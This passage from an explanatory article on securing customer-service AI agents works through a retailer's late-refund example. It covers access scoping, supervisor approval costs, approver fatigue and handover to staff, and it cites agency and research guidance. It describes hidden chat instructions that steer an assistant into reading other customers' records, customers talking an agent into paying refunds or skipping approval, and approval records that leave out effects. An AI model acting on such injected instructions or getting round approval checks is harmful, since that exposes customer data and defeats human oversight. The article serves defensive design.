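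The overlap also leaves a serious gap for customer data, because it limits the kinds of actions the agent can take but not whose records it can act on. If representatives may read any order and the agent may read orders, the overlap still covers all 500,000 customers. A reader of Eini's post had the same worry about agents working for a bank representative or a personnel department, which could reach much more data than a customer's agent.

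The danger increases when an AI agent hands a chat to a representative who has an AI assistant. An instruction hidden in the chat to look up other customers achieves nothing while the agent has only customer-level access. But once the assistant reads the same chat in the representative's session, it may have permission to carry out the instruction. The retailer can prevent this with a third limit, restricting the assistant to the case on the representative's screen.

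Other office software divides agents similarly. Workday's *Configure Security Policies for Agent Skills* describes "delegate" agents, which use the access of whoever invokes them, and "ambient" agents, which have their own. In Amazon Quick, actions that a person requests stay within that person's permissions, while automated workflows can reach anything their service login permits. If the retailer used such a workflow to process late returns overnight, when nobody was watching, the workflow could have wider access than if a representative had requested the same actions.

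### Asking a person to approve

When a refund needs human approval, the AI agent prepares it and software holds it until a supervisor agrees. For the coat, the supervisor would see the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money. The software should then pay exactly that amount to that card, so that nothing the customer types afterwards can change the refund.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because a customer who can persuade the agent to pay a refund can probably also persuade it that no approval is needed. The retailer could write the rule into the refund tool, for instance by holding every refund outside the return period for approval.

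Approval costs money and makes customers wait. If a supervisor who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes on each request, each one costs $1, and 200 a day would take nearly seven hours. Suppose the agent would otherwise pay every claim, and the supervisor catches 80% of the dishonest ones. Checking an $80 refund is then worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of claims are dishonest, since

0.8 × $80 × 0.016 ≈ $1.

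Checking a $5 refund is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the claims are dishonest. A retailer that requires approval for everything will therefore spend most of the money on checks that aren't worth making.

### Do approvers check, or just click?

The 80% in that example is a guess, and there is little published research to replace it. No study appears to have measured how carefully customer-service supervisors check an AI agent's requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, which is plausible, but they don't measure how often this happens. Christodorescu and colleagues list a human weak link in two of the 11 attacks on AI systems they analyse, which is evidence that people can fail as a safeguard but doesn't show how often they do.

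Sometimes the approver can't see everything they are approving. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which ask permission to run commands. They compared 111 approval records with what the commands then did. In 40 cases, the record's explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect, such as changing a file. A refund could have the same problem if approving it also cancelled a loyalty reward that the approval screen didn't show.

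Giving approvers more information can also mean interrupting them more often. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to the records, their policy triggered another approval request in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of those, the simpler record had already covered every kind of effect the command had. If most requests are unnecessary, people will probably read the next one less carefully.

Fixed rules can settle the clear cases, so that the retailer's supervisors get fewer questions and have more time for the others. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested software that tracks how information moves between agents and tools, then blocks an action, allows it or asks the user. The software stopped every attack in their benchmarks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as without it. An older design that isolates tools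 from one another lowered task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless actions. These weren't customer-service tests, and the rules have to suit the company.

The retailer can't tell from its approval rate whether supervisors are paying attention. If 2% of requests are dishonest, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time. A better test is to plant false requests among the real ones and have software block payment on them. If supervisors caught 40 of 50, the retailer could estimate that they catch 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. It could also test the claim about tiredness by comparing how many they catch at the start and end of a shift.

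If the model writes the supervisor's summary, it may repeat the customer's story as fact: "Customer was in hospital and a manager has agreed." If the story is false, the summary could mislead the supervisor. The supervisor's screen should show the return date, earlier exceptions and any recorded promise straight from the database, with the customer's own words marked as a claim.

### Handing the case to a representative

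A representative who takes over the chat can ask the customer questions, while a supervisor who approves requests sees only what the agent has prepared. The representative could ask the customer with the coat for a discharge letter with the medical details covered up, or offer store credit instead of a refund. The AI agent keeps its customer-level access throughout, so handing over the case doesn't let a hijacked agent do anything more.

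This is the most flexible arrangement and usually the most expensive. If a representative earns $24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, a late return costs $4 in wages. Handling all 200 daily requests this way would cost $800 and take 33 hours, or about a day's work for four people. Customers would also have to wait, perhaps until the next morning, and representatives can believe a false story too.

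The agent must also recognise when to hand a request over to a person. If it does so too rarely, honest customers get refusals that a person would have reversed, but if it does so whenever a customer insists, the retailer saves very little by using it. Customers should be able to ask for a person directly, so that reaching one doesn't depend on the model's assessment of their case.

The retailer can use different arrangements for different requests. Suppose the "check late return" tool settles 140 of the 200 requests, supervisors approve or refuse 40, and representatives take the remaining 20. Staff time would cost $40 for the supervisors and $80 for the representatives, or $120 a day instead of $800. The tool would settle the request about the coat. A representative would handle a customer with a $400 coat and a hospital letter, so the agent would need no more access for that customer than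 for any other.

### What security bodies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving AI agents unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out many customer-service agents, because even one customer's address can be sensitive. But the agencies evidently expect companies to run such agents, since they use a support agent as an example and explain how to secure it. Their more detailed advice fits the narrow arrangements well. They recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, a permission check for each request, and agents that by default stop and ask a person when uncertain.

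Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the partners, has separately given similar advice, recommending the minimum access for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. After several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions, it published interim advice on August 20, 2026, with formal guidance to follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The interim advice includes telling an agent when to stop and seek human approval, according to DIGIT. For the retailer, that instruction helps when an honest customer has an unusual problem, but the refund tool still has to enforce the limit against dishonest customers who argue with the agent.

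OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has one list for applications built on language models and a newer one for AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for planning against attacks, though they caution that the 2025 list for language models focuses on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. The retailer could use the lists to check for risks it has overlooked, but it would still have to decide who may approve a late return.

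NIST is still working out its advice, and a retailer that needs a design now can't wait for it. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle an agent acting on behalf of a person. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined from several sources. Their proposed project would begin with agents used inside organisations and might cover public-facing ones later. A separate NIST project will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

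The closest example to the retailer's situation is Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' imaginary furniture shop, whose chatbot answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. The chatbot does only what customers could do themselves on the website, and the researchers suggest, among other safeguards, blocking its access to any other customer's data during the session. This is essentially customer-level access. They assume that the chatbot doesn't read product reviews, so they consider hidden instructions in the shop's own documents unlikely. They worry mainly about text that the customer enters, including a malicious prompt that someone has tricked the customer into pasting.

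They consider three designs for the chatbot, and each would treat the late coat differently:

- A filter that rejects off-topic messages would let the request through, along with anything else the customer had put in the same message.
- A list of permitted requests would block it unless the developers had thought of late returns.
- The third design deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so that the message can't plant a malicious link there. The reply also couldn't mention the hospital stay.

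These designs keep an agent within the customer's rights, but they don't determine whether the customer should get the $80. The furniture shop would still need a rule or a person to make the exception.
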